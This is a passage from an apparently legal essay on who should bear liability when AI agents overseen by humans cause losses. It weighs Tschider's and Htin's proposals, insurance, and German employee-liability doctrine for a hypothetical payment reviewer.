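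Some lawyers think the overseer is the wrong starting point for liability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects that the supervisor who approves the last step can be liable while the designer of a faulty memory or retrieval component is not. In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Tschider (2024) proposes an American statute that would move much of this responsibility to the companies that build and license AI.

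Under that statute, developers would have to make a system safe enough to run without human supervision. They could count a human supervisor as a safeguard only if they showed that they had thoroughly designed the system for human oversight. A company that licenses a system would have to assess its risks and answer for those it accepted, and a company that skipped the assessment would be treated as having accepted them all. Individual users could be liable only for reckless or intentional conduct, not for negligence. Tschider also wants courts to refuse to enforce contracts that shift a developer's liability onto a natural person.

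If employees count as individual users, the payment reviewer would be better off than with a cap, since she would owe nothing for a careless approval. The client might be worse off, because the developer may have done nothing wrong if the agent worked as well as anyone could expect and the reviewer failed to check. A statute of this kind would therefore need to keep the firm liable for its reviewers' carelessness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cautions that when several parties can reduce a harm, any party with nothing at stake will tend to do too little. Whether the exemption works would therefore depend heavily on whether the reviewer fears losing her job.

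Htin would keep negligence law but ask more of companies. Htin argues that present laws require a human overseer without ensuring that the person is able to oversee anything. If a hospital uses AI to find tumours that no person can see in a scan, telling a doctor to verify its findings is pointless. Htin would make deployers liable for failing to design the work around human abilities. When an AI system causes harm that nobody can explain, courts would presume that the developer was negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised risk-management process. Developers and deployers would both have to keep monitoring the system and report serious failures.

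This would help the payment firm's client, who could sue over an impossible workload without proving that a particular reviewer had been careless. But a developer could use good paperwork to defend itself against claims over harms that the standard had not anticipated. A reviewer who had enough time, good training and a working stop button could apparently still owe the full loss if she was careless. Under Htin's approach she would benefit from a cap, while under Tschider's she would need one only for conduct worse than negligence.

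### Would victims go unpaid?

The most serious objection to a cap is that it protects a careless overseer at the expense of an innocent victim. The victim still recovers everything if the deployer is solvent and liable for the rest, but the cap can leave the victim with a loss if the deployer has collapsed and its insurance has lapsed, as the employer's had in *Merrett v Babb*. In that case, a $20,000 cap would cost the payment reviewer's client at most $10,000, but it could cost a patient harmed by a radiologist with $500,000 in savings as much as $480,000.

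Removing the cap whenever the deployer can't pay would help these victims, but it would also expose overseers to ruin because of their employers' finances. An overseer can rarely check whether her employer has kept up its premiums. Compulsory insurance is most important where agents can injure people, because patients and pedestrians, unlike business clients signing a contract, usually can't ask for proof of insurance beforehand. A public fund could pay when a deployer illegally has no insurance. Without such arrangements, the case for capping what a wealthy overseer owes to an injured stranger is weak.

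### Would oversight shrink to a signature?

Spatola warns that human oversight can become "procedural theater", and critics fear that a cap would make this more likely. But unlimited liability doesn't prevent it either, since a firm that only wants someone to sign off can hire people with almost no assets to lose.

Keeping the firm fully liable after a reviewer has approved a payment would do more to encourage proper checks. The law could also bar the firm from citing her approval as evidence of its own care unless it had given her the time and means to check. This condition borrows from Tschider's rule for developers.

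### Why should AI overseers get special treatment?

A forklift driver in England can also cause a loss many times her annual pay, and she might reasonably resent a law that capped only an AI overseer's liability. It would also be hard to decide who the cap should cover. If an accountant who approved an agent's work had a cap and one who did the same work by hand did not, people might add an agent to a task just to get the protection. As agents spread through offices, almost everyone could claim to be an overseer.

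Germany's Federal Labour Court (BAG 1992) argued for extending its limits on employees' liability to all work, which it did in 1994. A builder had sued his foreman after an excavator driver hit a gas pipe and the explosion did DM 244,263 of damage to a house, which the builder's insurance did not fully cover. The judges reasoned that an employer chooses the equipment, organises the work, takes the profit, and can improve supervision or buy insurance, while the employee has to work under the conditions the employer sets. They added that paying for the whole loss could leave an employee and his family living on the legal minimum for years and take away his reason to go on working.

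All of this applies to the payment reviewer, whose firm chooses the agent, the length of her queue and the information on her screen. But the BAG's case concerned a foreman on a building site, so the court's reasoning supports a limit for every employee more than one only for people who oversee AI. In England and other places without such a limit, a law covering all employees would be fairer and would avoid arguments about who counts as an overseer.

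A general employment law would leave out freelancers, who may have more to lose. They can try to negotiate a limit with the firm that hires them, but the contract may not bind an outsider who sues them. A separate rule for freelancers who oversee AI agents would be easier to justify if it applied only when the deployer had insurance and remained liable for the rest of the loss.
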